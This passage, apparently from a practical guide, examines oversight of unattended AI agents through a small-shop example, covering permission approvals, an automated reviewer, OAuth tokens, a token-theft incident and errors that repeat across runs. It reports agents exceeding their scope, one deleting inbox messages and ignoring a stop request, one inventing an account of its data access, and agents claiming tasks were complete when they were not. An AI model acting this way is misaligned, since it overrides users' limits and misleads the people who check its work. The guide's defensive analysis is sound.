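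*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, involving things such as email and a trip to the airport. The day's goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

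One group had to approve or deny every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The people who saw every action approved 40% of the overreach. Fatigue can't explain much of this, because the session took only about 11 minutes. Many of the extra actions looked helpful, and some participants may have liked them. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which is a minor overreach. But 12 of them also let it read private messages that had nothing to do with the job.

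Still, people who were asked every time blocked about 60% of the overreach, compared with 54% for the group whose requests a model had screened and about 40% for those who wrote their own rules. The gap between asking every time and writing rules held up after statistical correction. Individual approvals let some overreach through, but the rules people wrote for themselves let through more, so the experiment doesn't support dropping individual approvals as useless.

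The rules failed because most of them left the decision to a person, which matters a great deal when nobody is present. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because a person clicked "allow", and 15 ran automatically.

In a background run, "ask" means that the run will wait or skip the action, depending on the product. It doesn't postpone the decision to a better moment. An owner who answers "ask" to everything, as 16 of the 35 rule-writers did, gets a task that rarely finishes by itself, and she will probably switch to "always allow".

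The results from the group with the screening model are more hopeful. The model referred ten actions to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach, and the participants approved 46% of the overreach. If nobody had been there and the software had skipped every referred action, it would have prevented all seven, but it would also have skipped three actions that the job required. On that day, the user's absence would have been safer. This was a single scripted day with one fixed set of model decisions, which is too little evidence to base a product on, but it does count against the assumption that human approval is always the stronger check.

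Participants in Yan's study had nothing real at stake, and their assignment was only partly random because the last people to join all went into the rule-writing group. Despite these weaknesses, it is notable that people in every group reported high control over the assistant, including the group that had blocked the least.

### Letting a second model decide

If people approve requests by habit, a second model might at least read each one. In the system that Trębacz and colleagues describe, Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can edit certain files and run local commands but can't use the internet. When it needs to go beyond those limits, a separate agent approves or refuses the request after weighing the user's intent, the security policy, the environment and the likely effect. OpenAI gives this decision to an agent with no task to finish because it trains the main agent to complete the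 user's task, which creates pressure to treat any approval as an obstacle.

The company published a snapshot of its own use in April 2026, which it calls illustrative. Out of 10,000 actions:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7.
- After 4 of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

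With the reviewer, people faced three interruptions instead of 720. That is a large improvement for anyone who wants to leave an agent running overnight, and it removes most of the temptation to switch the safeguards off.

The snapshot's seven refusals in 720 could mean that the agent almost never tried anything harmful, or that the reviewer let many harmful actions through. The refusal count can't distinguish between these because it doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful.

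The snapshot's seven refusals are consistent with very different numbers of missed harmful actions. Suppose all seven refusals were correct and the reviewer catches a share *r* of harmful actions. It then missed about 7 × (1 − *r*) / *r*. That is roughly one if it catches nine in ten, seven if it catches half, and 63 if it catches one in ten.

Narrowing the range requires measuring *r* separately, and OpenAI tested the reviewer on synthetic cases where the right answer was known. The reviewer refused 90.3% of cases in which an agent was overeager, for example by transferring data the user hadn't meant to share, weakening security or doing something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of cases covering three kinds of prompt injection, in which an agent has read text containing an attacker's instructions. These results make the optimistic reading of the snapshot more likely but don't confirm it,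 since synthetic cases may be easier or harder to recognize than real ones.

OpenAI's approval figure for real work is weaker evidence. The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample from March 2026, but users had already approved those requests. If they did so by habit, the reviewer's agreement with them shows that it won't frustrate users, but not that its decisions are correct. The 93% approval rate among Claude Code users is similarly ambiguous, since it may reflect careless users, a well-behaved agent, or both.

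For the shop, the miss rate matters more than the refusal rate. Suppose the assistant writes 20 replies each weekday, or about 5,200 a year, and one in a hundred is bad enough that somebody should stop it. Of those 52 bad replies, a reviewer as good as the one in OpenAI's test of overeager actions would stop 47 and let five through. Five bad emails a year might be fine for a shop that sells jumpers, but not for a clinic.

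The real number could well be higher in office work. A programming agent does most of its work in a sandbox, where mistakes stay contained, whereas an email to a customer leaves the business immediately. The tests also covered actions that are dangerous in themselves, whereas a reply with the wrong delivery date breaks no security policy, and a reviewer without information about the courier has no reason to stop it.

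OpenAI warns against treating auto-review as a guarantee of security, and its own testers found cases where the reviewer approved actions it shouldn't have. The reviewer also cannot see what happens inside the sandbox, and OpenAI doesn't present it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. For an unattended task, using the reviewer is clearly better than proceeding without any review. But somebody still has to check a sample of the actions it approved, because a count of refusals doesn't reveal mistaken approvals.

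### When the model has to keep the rules itself

Robb's instruction to check before any pickup, the shop owner's "answer routine emails only" and many of the other rules people write for their agents are sentences that a model reads and is supposed to follow. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The programmer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. It may have been, since a user who says no often wants the agent to find another acceptable route. But a user who was asleep would have even less chance of finding out.

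AI companies test how well their models stay within such limits, and newer models don't always do better. On September 28, 2026, an OpenAI safety executive said the company was holding back its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News, the executive's reason was that the model fell slightly short on "staying within scope and authorization". In other words, it was too likely to go beyond what the user had asked for or allowed. The next day, OpenAI introduced dots on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman played down the delay, telling CNBC that the new model was "a little bit worse" on a few tests.

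In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also described using several layers of protection, so that a failure in one need not lead to harm. The two statements are compatible, and the decision to hold the model back was a good one. A small decline that hardly matters in a chat can matter a lot in an agent that acts hundreds of times between its owner's checks.

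A saved task can keep running after the vendor replaces the model its owner tested it on. A shop owner might write a rule in October, watch the assistant follow it for two weeks and stop checking. If the vendor replaces the model in January, her rule stays the same, but her evidence that the assistant follows it is out of date. She should repeat the test run whenever the model changes, if the product tells her that it has.

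Rules that separate software enforces are less exposed to this, because the main model can't make exceptions to them. They can still fail if the software misjudges which actions a rule covers. Yan built a prototype that used a model to sort tools into categories such as sending and deleting, then simulated a "never" rule for each category. These rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. When the prototype referred uncertain cases to the user, the share that could pass without review fell to 11%, and unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the sorting would probably work better on ordinary ones, but Yan concludes that it is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

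The firmest limit is to deny the assistant the means to act. If the shop's email connection lets it read and draft messages but not send them, it cannot send a customer a wrong promise through that connection, even if a rule is misread, a tired person clicks "approve" or a reviewer is too lenient.

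## Giving, limiting and withdrawing recurring access

The shop's assistant can open the inbox at 8:00 on a Tuesday because the owner connected it one evening in October. She hasn't typed a password for it since. The permissions she granted that evening set the outer limit on what the assistant can read or send, and on what a thief could take.

### How an assistant stays connected

Most connectors rely on OAuth, a standard that lets an application use a person's account without having the password. For the shop it works like this:

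1. The owner clicks a button to connect Gmail. Her browser opens a Google page that lists the access the assistant needs. She signs in on that page, so the assistant's software never receives her password.
2. When she agrees, Google issues two tokens, which are long strings of characters that work like keys. The access token opens the mailbox and typically expires after an hour or so. The refresh token lasts much longer, and its only use is to obtain new access tokens.
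3. By 8:00 the next morning, the access token has expired. The software sends Google the refresh token and gets a new access token. The owner sees nothing, and the language model has no part in it.
4. The software renews access in this way until the refresh token expires or somebody revokes it.

One click in October can therefore support about 260 runs a year. A thief who steals only the short-lived access token loses access within the hour. A stolen refresh token is much worse, because the thief may be able to keep renewing access. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains that such tokens can give lasting access without a password or a second sign-in step. Misuse is also hard to spot, because the requests appear to come from an application that the account's owner approved.

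### Why the permission is wider than the job

A scope is a named category of access, such as "read email" or "send email", and each token carries the scopes that the user accepted. The owner wants the assistant to read the customer emails that arrived since yesterday and answer the routine ones. But her email service may only offer access to the whole mailbox, because its engineers had to define scopes that would suit thousands of applications.

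Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that fixed scopes suit agents badly. A conventional application performs a few actions its developers chose in advance, so a user who accepts its scopes has a fair idea of what it will do. An agent chooses its actions as it runs. The scope "send email" covers a delivery update, an apology and a promise of a full refund, and the token stays the same whatever the circumstances.

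A credential can also allow more than the user approved. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows an assistant to send one summary to one person, Alice. The software records this limit correctly but issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail service verifies that the credential is genuine and would deliver the summary to Bob as well, so the user's limit is lost even though every component has worked properly.

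Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a relation between two sets. In simplified form, if *P* is everything the user approved and *E* is everything the credentials and checks make possible, then *E* must lie inside *P*:

*E* ⊆ *P*

In the example, *P* contains one message to Alice, while *E* contains any message to anybody. Either the mail service or software that checks requests before they reach it has to restore the missing limits. Meta uses the second approach in Muse. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a separate system called Sentinel decides whether to allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. Meta says that people can grant reading without writing and can limit a permission to a particular task or service. These permissions are narrower than most scopes, but they don't help people who choose "allow always", as Matt Robb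 did.

The shop's owner could also change the job so that it needs less access. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to prepare the same report. One processes approved records locally, and the other fetches more data and sends it to an outside analysis service. Even if the second were limited to the access it strictly needs, it would still have more than the first. If the shop's owner used a separate email address for customer orders, she could give the assistant access to that inbox without exposing emails from her accountant. If the dashboard can email yesterday's totals to the same address, the assistant doesn't need access to the dashboard at all. Both changes take some work to set up once, and neither depends on a model following a rule.

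### Email, business figures and messages

The shop's assistant has three kinds of access, and they carry different risks.

Read-only access to email is riskier than it sounds. A mailbox holds years of private history, most of it irrelevant to today's orders. Engadget points out that if someone has ever emailed a copy of an ID, a tax document or a medical record, an agent with access to the account can see it. Much of the history also belongs to other people, who never agreed to the agent's access. And many online services email a reset link or sign-in code when a customer forgets a password, so whoever can read the mailbox can often take over those accounts, including the shop's bank or web hosting if they have no further protection. The owner can remove most of the risk of account takeover by connecting a mailbox that isn't the recovery address for anything important.

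Sales figures contain fewer surprises, but a competitor or a landlord about to renegotiate the rent would want them. An assistant that can only read them can still cause a bad decision. If it counts refunds as sales, the owner may order 40 jumpers too many. For a morning summary, it needs yesterday's totals and perhaps last week's for comparison, but not customers' names or permission to change prices.

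An assistant with access to a messaging account can send messages as the account's owner. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search a person's text messages, draft replies and send them. Fortune (2026) reports that users must choose to install it and grant several system permissions, including Full Disk Access, which covers far more than messages. OpenAI says that enabling the plugin doesn't by itself make ChatGPT start reading conversations. Fortune also quotes a critic who objects that the people at the other end will never find out that a third party is involved. If they don't know, they have no reason to be careful, and they have no setting to change.

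Users of the plugin can also give persistent approval, which lets ChatGPT send messages without asking. OpenAI advises users to be careful before doing this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to*, OpenAI also acknowledges that certain tasks can disable the approval prompt, so even users who keep the prompt can't fully rely on it.

Staff would probably close the shop early if they saw a message in the team channel from the owner's account telling them to. Ibrahim and Li argue that agents should have their own identities and shouldn't impersonate their users. Where the product allows it, the owner should give the assistant a separate account with an obvious name, so that her staff can decide when to check with her.

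### How access grows unnoticed

People usually give an assistant broad access gradually, rather than in a single decision. They might connect a calendar in March and a mailbox in May, each for a good reason, and a later feature then uses both.

Claude Code routines include every connector by default. A routine's network settings restrict which websites it can reach, but they don't limit its connectors, because connector traffic passes through Anthropic's servers. A connector therefore works until the owner removes it, even if its website isn't on the permitted list. A safer default would include no connectors and let Claude ask for the ones the job needs while the owner is still there to answer.

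By contrast, connecting most apps to ChatGPT doesn't create an event-triggered task. But connecting a financial account may create a weekly finances update, and OpenAI says that people who had already connected their accounts may receive a single notification when it adds the task. Someone who gives access for one purpose, perhaps to ask about last month's spending, can therefore end up with a recurring task. The update is probably useful to many people, but OpenAI could have offered a button to turn it on instead.

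The case of Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., is harder to judge. In September 2026 he was testing Muse on a Mac mini and an iPhone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, Muse suggested that his decision to keep last year's iPhone, which he had been texting a podcast co-host about, would make a good article. Aten thought he had explicitly refused it access to his messages. When he asked how it knew, Muse replied that its Mac app could read incoming notifications and that it had no access to his chat history. He then found that the app was syncing the Mac's message database, up to row 187,462.

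David Singleton, a Meta executive, replied that message syncing is opt-in, which implied that Aten had turned it on. Aten remains certain that he didn't. He thinks it would still be "really bad" if he had clicked something without realizing, because a system shouldn't surprise people like that.

An independent test supports Meta on the technical point. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding test code to his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs outside Apple's app sandbox. macOS blocked the app from reading the message database without Full Disk Access. When he tried to reach the messages by controlling another app that might already have that access, the Mac displayed a prompt that Aten would have noticed. Reece concludes that Muse probably can't read the database without permission, and that it made up its explanation about notifications.

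Aten most likely gave permission at some point without understanding what it covered, although nobody has established this and he denies granting Full Disk Access. His complaint about the design holds either way. He is a tech columnist who was deliberately testing the product on a computer he kept for that purpose, yet the agent had access he thought he had withheld, and it gave him a wrong answer when he asked about it. People should check what an assistant can reach in the settings of the computer and of each connected service, because the assistant's own description may be invented.

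### A fresh permission for every run

Ordinary OAuth access is always available to the software that holds the tokens, although the shop's task needs it for only a few minutes each weekday. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a way to narrow this. Their design, AgentBound, separates the owner's long-term consent from the permission to act. In the shop, with invented details, it would work as follows:

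1. The owner signs a standing delegation. It names the assistant, the schedule (weekdays at 8:00), the widest access any run may have, and a final date, say March 31. Nobody can open the mailbox with it. It only allows the AgentBound software to issue short-lived permissions.
2. At 8:00 on Tuesday, the software checks that the delegation is still valid and fetches the latest version of the owner's rules, which Kaul and colleagues call a constitution. On Monday night she added "no refunds without my approval".
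3. The software issues a task delegation for this run alone. It has its own identifier, a scope no wider than the standing delegation allows, a reference to Monday night's version of the rules, and an expiry time of 8:15.
4. Before each action, the software makes three checks. It asks whether the task delegation covers the action, whether the owner's rules allow it, and what the outside service has declared about its effects, such as whether anyone can reverse it. Each check ends in "permit", "review" or "deny", and the strictest answer wins.
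5. At 8:15 the permission expires. Wednesday's run needs a new one.

On Tuesday the assistant posts the sales summary, which passes all three checks. It then proposes a reply promising a customer a refund. The delegation covers sending replies, but the new rule requires review, so the message waits for the owner. If the assistant tried to delete an email, which the delegation doesn't cover, the software would block it. The owner couldn't override the block by tapping "approve" on her phone. She would have to sign a wider delegation, which makes it harder to expand the assistant's access in a hurry.

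With 15-minute permissions, the assistant could act for 75 minutes a week, less than 1% of the time. A thief who stole Tuesday's permission at 8:10 would have five minutes to use it. The owner's latest rules also apply automatically, so a standing delegation recovers a little of the up-to-date judgement she brings to a one-off request. She still has to write the rules down, so the courier's 7:30 phone call would help only if she changed them before 8:00.

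Gmail doesn't recognize AgentBound's permissions, so some software must still hold the ordinary Gmail tokens and refuse any request that lacks a valid task delegation. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that work similarly, with an intermediary that keeps the credentials away from the agent. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that AgentBound has no effect if the agent can reach Gmail by another route. They also assume that nobody has compromised the enforcement software or its signing keys, and they leave prompt injection out of scope.

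There is also no evidence yet of how well AgentBound works. The paper specifies a benchmark, including a measure of how many forbidden actions get through, but reports no results. Readers therefore can't tell from it how often AgentBound would stop a legitimate reply, or how many owners would write rules good enough for the checks to matter. Separating lasting consent from momentary permission is still a good idea, and a vendor could adopt it without the rest of the system.

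AgentBound treats every run the same. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes varying permissions with risk. Agents would keep standing permissions for routine work that is low-stakes and easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only when it needs it and only for as long as the task lasts, with approval from a person or a third party where appropriate. The paper also proposes that permissions specify the operation as well as the tool, even limiting an agent to read-only access to certain rows of a database.

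For the shop, this suggests giving the assistant standing permission to read the rows with yesterday's totals and post a summary. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible, so the assistant could write drafts every morning but would need separate permission to send them. Reading the inbox is harder to classify because it changes nothing but can expose sensitive information, such as a medical record, and that exposure can't be undone. Their framework accounts for this by also considering how much sensitive context a task requires.

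The two proposals work well together, since AgentBound's short-lived delegation is one way to provide the temporary access that Tomašev and colleagues propose. Neither removes the wait when the owner is on the bus, so somebody still has to sort the shop's replies by risk.

### Limits on time, runs and money

An expiry date is the most dependable limit because it works even when the owner has forgotten the task exists. AgentBound's standing delegation includes one, and Claude Code's /loop tasks expire after seven days. Automatic pausing is weaker. OpenAI may pause inactive tasks, but a task that sends wrong answers every morning is active by any ordinary measure. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a more useful trigger. Software would cancel an agent's tokens as soon as monitoring detects suspicious behaviour, though this would help only with behaviour the monitoring can recognize.

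Limits on the number of runs reduce how many a faulty task can complete in a given time, but the total can still be large. At ChatGPT's limit of 30 event-triggered runs an hour, a fault that began at midnight could affect 240 runs before the owner got up at eight. Under the rules Anthropic published in mid-2026, an organization that had turned on usage credits could also exceed its daily allowance of routine runs by paying for the extra use. A business relying on that allowance to contain a faulty task would need to check whether credits are turned on.

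Agents or runs can together exceed a spending limit even when each one obeys its own. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item, which passes the job to two purchasing agents. Each may buy one item, so together they buy two. The same could happen if the shop's assistant may refund up to $50 a day and two customer emails start two runs at once. Each run finds the full $50 available and refunds it, so the shop pays out $100. A shared record can prevent this if each run reserves the money there before it pays. The check and the reservation have to happen in a single step, or both runs could reserve the same $50.

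Interrupted payments cause a related problem. If a $20 refund times out, the money may or may not have been sent. Conventional payment software gives each payment a fixed identifier so that the provider can recognize a second attempt and ignore it. But an agent may respond to the timeout by changing its plan, perhaps offering $20 of store credit instead, which the identifier can't match to the original refund. Until someone confirms what happened to the first payment, the shared record should treat that $20 as spent.

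### Stopping the task, revoking access and deleting copies

Ending a standing delegation takes the owner up to three steps, and the "delete" button usually completes only one.

| What the owner does | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses or deletes the scheduled task | Future runs of that task | The connection to Gmail, its tokens and the records of earlier runs |
| Disconnects Gmail and revokes the tokens | New reading and sending through that connection | Messages already sent and information already copied |
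| Deletes the stored copies | Later use of those copies | Copies in other people's hands |

Deleting a Claude Code routine leaves its past sessions and their contents in the user's list. Deleting a ChatGPT task leaves the associated chat. In both products, users manage connected apps separately from tasks, so if a user deletes a task that summarizes her email each morning, the next task she creates may have the same access to her mailbox.

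Revoking the tokens is more thorough, and in an emergency the owner should do it first. She can usually do it from the security settings of the connected account, which works even if the assistant's software is the problem. Depending on the service, an access token the software already holds may keep working until it expires. Revocation also can't cancel a request that another service has already accepted, so if the assistant has just submitted a refund, the owner has to contact the payment provider.

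A routine that other software can start has its own token, which can be used only to start that routine. Revoking the token stops other software from starting the routine, but the routine continues to run on its schedule.

Copies are the hardest part of withdrawing access, because a useful assistant makes them constantly. Customers' names may survive in a session transcript, a summary in the team channel and the notes an agent keeps for its next run. Sharing a task also creates copies of the task itself. OpenAI lets people share a task's instructions by link, and anyone who has already scheduled a copy keeps it after the owner deletes the link. OpenAI sensibly leaves credentials and connected data out of the link, so each copy runs with its new owner's accounts.

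### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use to deal with sales enquiries. Its customers had connected it to Salesforce, where many businesses store their customer records. From August 8 to at least August 18, 2025, attackers used stolen Drift OAuth tokens to export large volumes of data from those Salesforce accounts, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google's researchers knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

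The tokens included refresh tokens. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers took records of support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities, then deleted their query jobs to make detection less likely. They also looked for credentials that customers had left in those records, such as access keys for Amazon's cloud service.

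Field Effect reports that Salesloft, the company behind Drift, confirmed the breach on August 19 and revoked all of Drift's connections to Salesforce the next day. By then the theft had been under way for at least twelve days. On August 28, Google confirmed that the attackers also had tokens for Drift Email, which gave them limited access to some Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token connected with Drift as compromised, according to Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025).

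These accounts don't suggest that the AI model did anything wrong. The same theft could have happened to any product with lasting access to so many companies' records. But AI assistants give people a reason to connect more services and leave them connected. Careful approval settings and excellent rules would not have helped a shop that used Drift, because the attackers used the tokens to access Salesforce directly.

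Permissions that expire after 15 minutes might have helped a lot if the thieves had found only those, but would have helped much less if the thieves had also reached the system that issues them. Revoking Drift's tokens on August 20 did not disable the keys in the exported records. Google told affected organizations to replace the credentials for every application connected to Drift and to search those systems for signs of intrusion.

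## Errors that repeat or build up over many runs

Suppose the shop's owner has limited the assistant's access sensibly and nobody has stolen its tokens. It will still get some mornings wrong, and a schedule multiplies even a small failure rate. If each run fails with probability *p*, and one failure has no bearing on the next, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that a single run goes well. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* runs go well.

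| Failure rate per run | Number of runs | Failures expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 250 (about a year of weekdays) | 5 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 250 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 720 (one day at ChatGPT's limit for event-triggered tasks) | 0.72 | 51% |

If an assistant writes about 250 summaries a year and gets 98 in 100 right, the owner should expect about five bad ones a year. For a 90% chance of a year without any, the failure rate would have to be below about one run in 2,400. Some jobs don't need that rate because their errors do little harm, such as misspelling a product name, but errors like refunding the wrong customer matter even at five a year.

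### How consistent current models are

Most test scores are a poor guide to *p* because they show whether a model can do something, not whether it does it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency instead. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and they come in families of four close variants.

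The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on single tries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they failed because they were inconsistent, not because they lacked the ability.

The shop's assistant may well do better than this. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. An assistant that receives yesterday's totals as text should be more dependable than one that reads them off a chart in a screenshot. But each test question needs only one answer, while a morning's work in the shop takes dozens of steps.

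The owner's trial run has the same weakness as a single-try score. Even after 100 clean runs in a row, the failure rate could still be 3%, because an assistant with that rate would complete 100 runs without a failure about one time in twenty.

### Faults that last

The formula assumes that an error in one run doesn't make an error in the next run more likely, but this isn't true of many faults. If the saved instruction contains a wrong email address, for example, the assistant will use it every morning until somebody corrects it.

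Suppose each good run has a 1-in-500 chance of starting a fault that spoils that run and all later ones. The owner would have a 61% chance of getting through a year of 250 runs without a fault, but averaged over many such years, about 53 of the 250 runs would be bad. If each run instead had an independent 2% chance of failing, which is ten times higher, only five would be bad on average. If the owner fixed each lasting fault within a week, the average would fall from 53 to two or three, so the number of bad runs depends heavily on how soon somebody finds the fault.

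In *ReLiveGym*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) saw lasting faults when they ran agents for simulated weeks. They replayed real news, market prices and Reddit posts on a simulated clock, using only material from after March 1, 2026, so that the models could not have learned it in training. The eight tasks included a daily news digest, price checks and alerts about news likely to move a prediction market. They tested eight models and ran each set-up three to six times.

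Among the five strongest models on each task, the largest source of variation in the scores was the difference between repeated runs of the same model in the same set-up. Some of this came from isolated misjudgements, which would average out over a longer test. The rest came from habits that an agent kept up for days:

- An agent using Claude Haiku produced the daily digest normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day.
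- An agent using Qwen3.7 Plus, which had to find Reddit posts that would become popular, woke only every 12 hours and scored 5.5 out of 100. Runs that woke every six hours scored 38.
- Another Qwen agent woke on schedule every time and did nothing.

The shop's 8:00 task is safe from the first two of these because its software decides when the assistant starts. An always-on agent that decides when to look again is more exposed to both. In two tasks that required a web browser, agents that set their own sleep times sometimes skipped whole days, and agents on a schedule did far better.

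The same tests also give grounds for optimism. Qwen3.7 Plus had the best on-time accuracy on routine work such as the digest and the price checks, and in some cases its accuracy was perfect across repeated runs. A morning summary is closer to this routine work than to forecasting. Jin and colleagues also left out the most powerful models because a single run would have cost too much.

### Silent failures

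One Thursday the connection to the sales dashboard lapses. The assistant reads the inbox, finds no sales figures and posts a neat summary with the line "No sales to report", which the staff take to mean a slow day.

Software easily detects a crashed session, but it can't distinguish a day with little activity from a missing connection unless someone has set it up to do so. When a connection is missing, the routine's history would still show a green status, which Anthropic warns does not mean the task succeeded. The problem would appear only in the transcript, and an owner who sees a column of green marks has little reason to open one.

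Microsoft has a similar dashboard for scheduled tasks run by agents that look after a company's cloud systems. As of May 2026, it shows each task as on, off, ended or failed, and counts the task's completed runs, which Microsoft describes as successful executions. If an agent checked the wrong server every hour, the dashboard would presumably still count 24 more successful runs each day.

The shop's owner can make a missing connection easier to spot by asking for details found only in the dashboard. If every summary has to include the number of orders and the time of the latest one, an assistant without the dashboard must leave a visible gap or invent something. The owner should also instruct the assistant to report "I couldn't open the dashboard" at the top, and never to treat missing figures as zero.

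Reviewers can't rely only on an assistant's own account of its work. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases in which an agent did a job in ways its user didn't expect. They found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. In about one in ten of these failures, the agent misreported what it had done. One user learned that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise.

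Mittal and colleagues then showed short descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users of AI agents. Participants expected the kinds of failure they considered more serious to be harder to notice. This may be partly because people judge a failure to be more serious when it is hidden. Many participants were software engineers, who can often compare an agent's report with the changed code, but the shop's staff have only the summary unless they open the dashboard.

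### Actions done twice

When a refund request times out, the shop may already have paid. If the assistant tries again, a customer owed $20 may get $40, and if it gives up, the customer may get nothing.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents handle this in 25,930 episodes with nine models. Li built six imitation services, including billing, email and support tickets, and made requests to them fail in controlled ways. A ledger recorded every action that took effect.

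When a service had acted but its confirmation was lost, a model could avoid repeating the action by checking whether it had gone through. The strongest models, when instructed to do everything exactly once, made this check and repeated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for weaker models. But the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes when the timed-out request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered one request twice.

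Li proves that checking alone can't prevent this. A refund request might have vanished for good, or it might be stuck and go through in ten minutes. Until then, every record the assistant can look up is the same in both cases. An assistant that always gets the refund made must eventually send a second request if the first one vanished. If it does so within ten minutes, it will also send a second request when the first is only stuck, and the customer will get two refunds. Waiting longer helps only if the assistant has a firm upper limit on the delay, and few services publish one.

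Conventional payment software prevents duplicate payments by giving each payment a unique, fixed identifier, which engineers call an idempotency key. The service acts at most once on any key, so the software can safely repeat a request with the same key, even if the first request arrives late.

The key has to be the same on every attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives this recipe:

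*key* = hash(*agent*, *type of action*, *content*, *time period*)

A hash function turns the same input into the same short code every time. A key made by hashing a request's content and time period suits an ordinary program, which repeats the request exactly. But a language model may word its message a little differently on the second attempt, which changes the key. A retry just after the hour might also fall into a new time period and get a new key. The shop would do better with a key based on the reason for the action, such as "refund for torn jumper, order 212". That key stays the same however the assistant words the message, and it also stops Wednesday's run from repeating Tuesday's refund.

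In Li's tests, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% when every service accepted keys, with no other change. Agents attached them in 98% of episodes. In all the remaining duplicates, an agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on a retry. When separate software attached the keys, every required action happened exactly once in 99% of episodes.

Duplicate emails are harder to prevent. Li's imitation mail service accepts no keys, and its search takes two minutes to show a sent message, so an agent that searches sooner won't find the reply it just sent. If the shop's mail service works this way, the owner can have the assistant label each customer email "answering" before it replies, change the label to "answered" afterwards, and never reply to an email that already has either label. If a run stops partway, the customer may get no reply but won't get two, and the leftover "answering"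 label shows the owner which email to check.

The assistant probably won't tell her about a duplicate. In 90% of the episodes that produced one, the agent reported that it had completed the task, and often it had seen nothing to suggest otherwise.

### Instructions that no longer fit

In October the owner noticed that the assistant was counting refunds as sales, so she added "subtract refunds from sales" to the saved instruction. In January the company behind the dashboard redefined "sales" to exclude refunds, but the assistant kept subtracting them. On a day with $1,000 of orders and $80 of refunds, the dashboard showed $920 and the assistant reported $840.

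The owner's correction, which was right in October, now makes the reported figure wrong on days with refunds. The size of the error varies from day to day, and the figure still looks plausible. No error message appears because every part of the system is working.

Staff changes cause similar trouble. Suppose the assistant has instructions to forward damage complaints to Priya, who leaves in February. If her mailbox stays open, the assistant keeps sending complaints there and nobody reads them. A colleague forwarding them by hand would notice that she had left.

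In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues examined, only 35 of the 6,623 failures, or 0.5%, involved an agent that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. This doesn't show that such failures are rare in scheduled work. Many of the posts came from programming communities, and a programming session often ends before circumstances, such as who works at the company, change. People also report only the failures they notice. Mittal and colleagues found no relationship between the number of reports of each kind of failure and the share of participants who had experienced it.

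The owner can make an outdated instruction easier to catch by writing the reason next to the rule, such as "subtract refunds, because the dashboard counts them as sales (October 2026)". Anyone who rereads it can then check whether the reason still holds, and a capable model might detect a conflict with the dashboard's new definition. She can also name a role instead of a person, and keep the current names in a staff list that the assistant reads at each run. An end date also helps. Microsoft lets users set an end date or a maximum number of runs for a scheduled task.

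### A changed model or tool under the same instruction

A vendor can also replace the model while the instruction stays the same. The old model might have left exchange requests for the owner, while the new one treats them as "routine emails" and answers them. Both readings are plausible, and the owner never specified which one she meant because the old model happened to do what she wanted.

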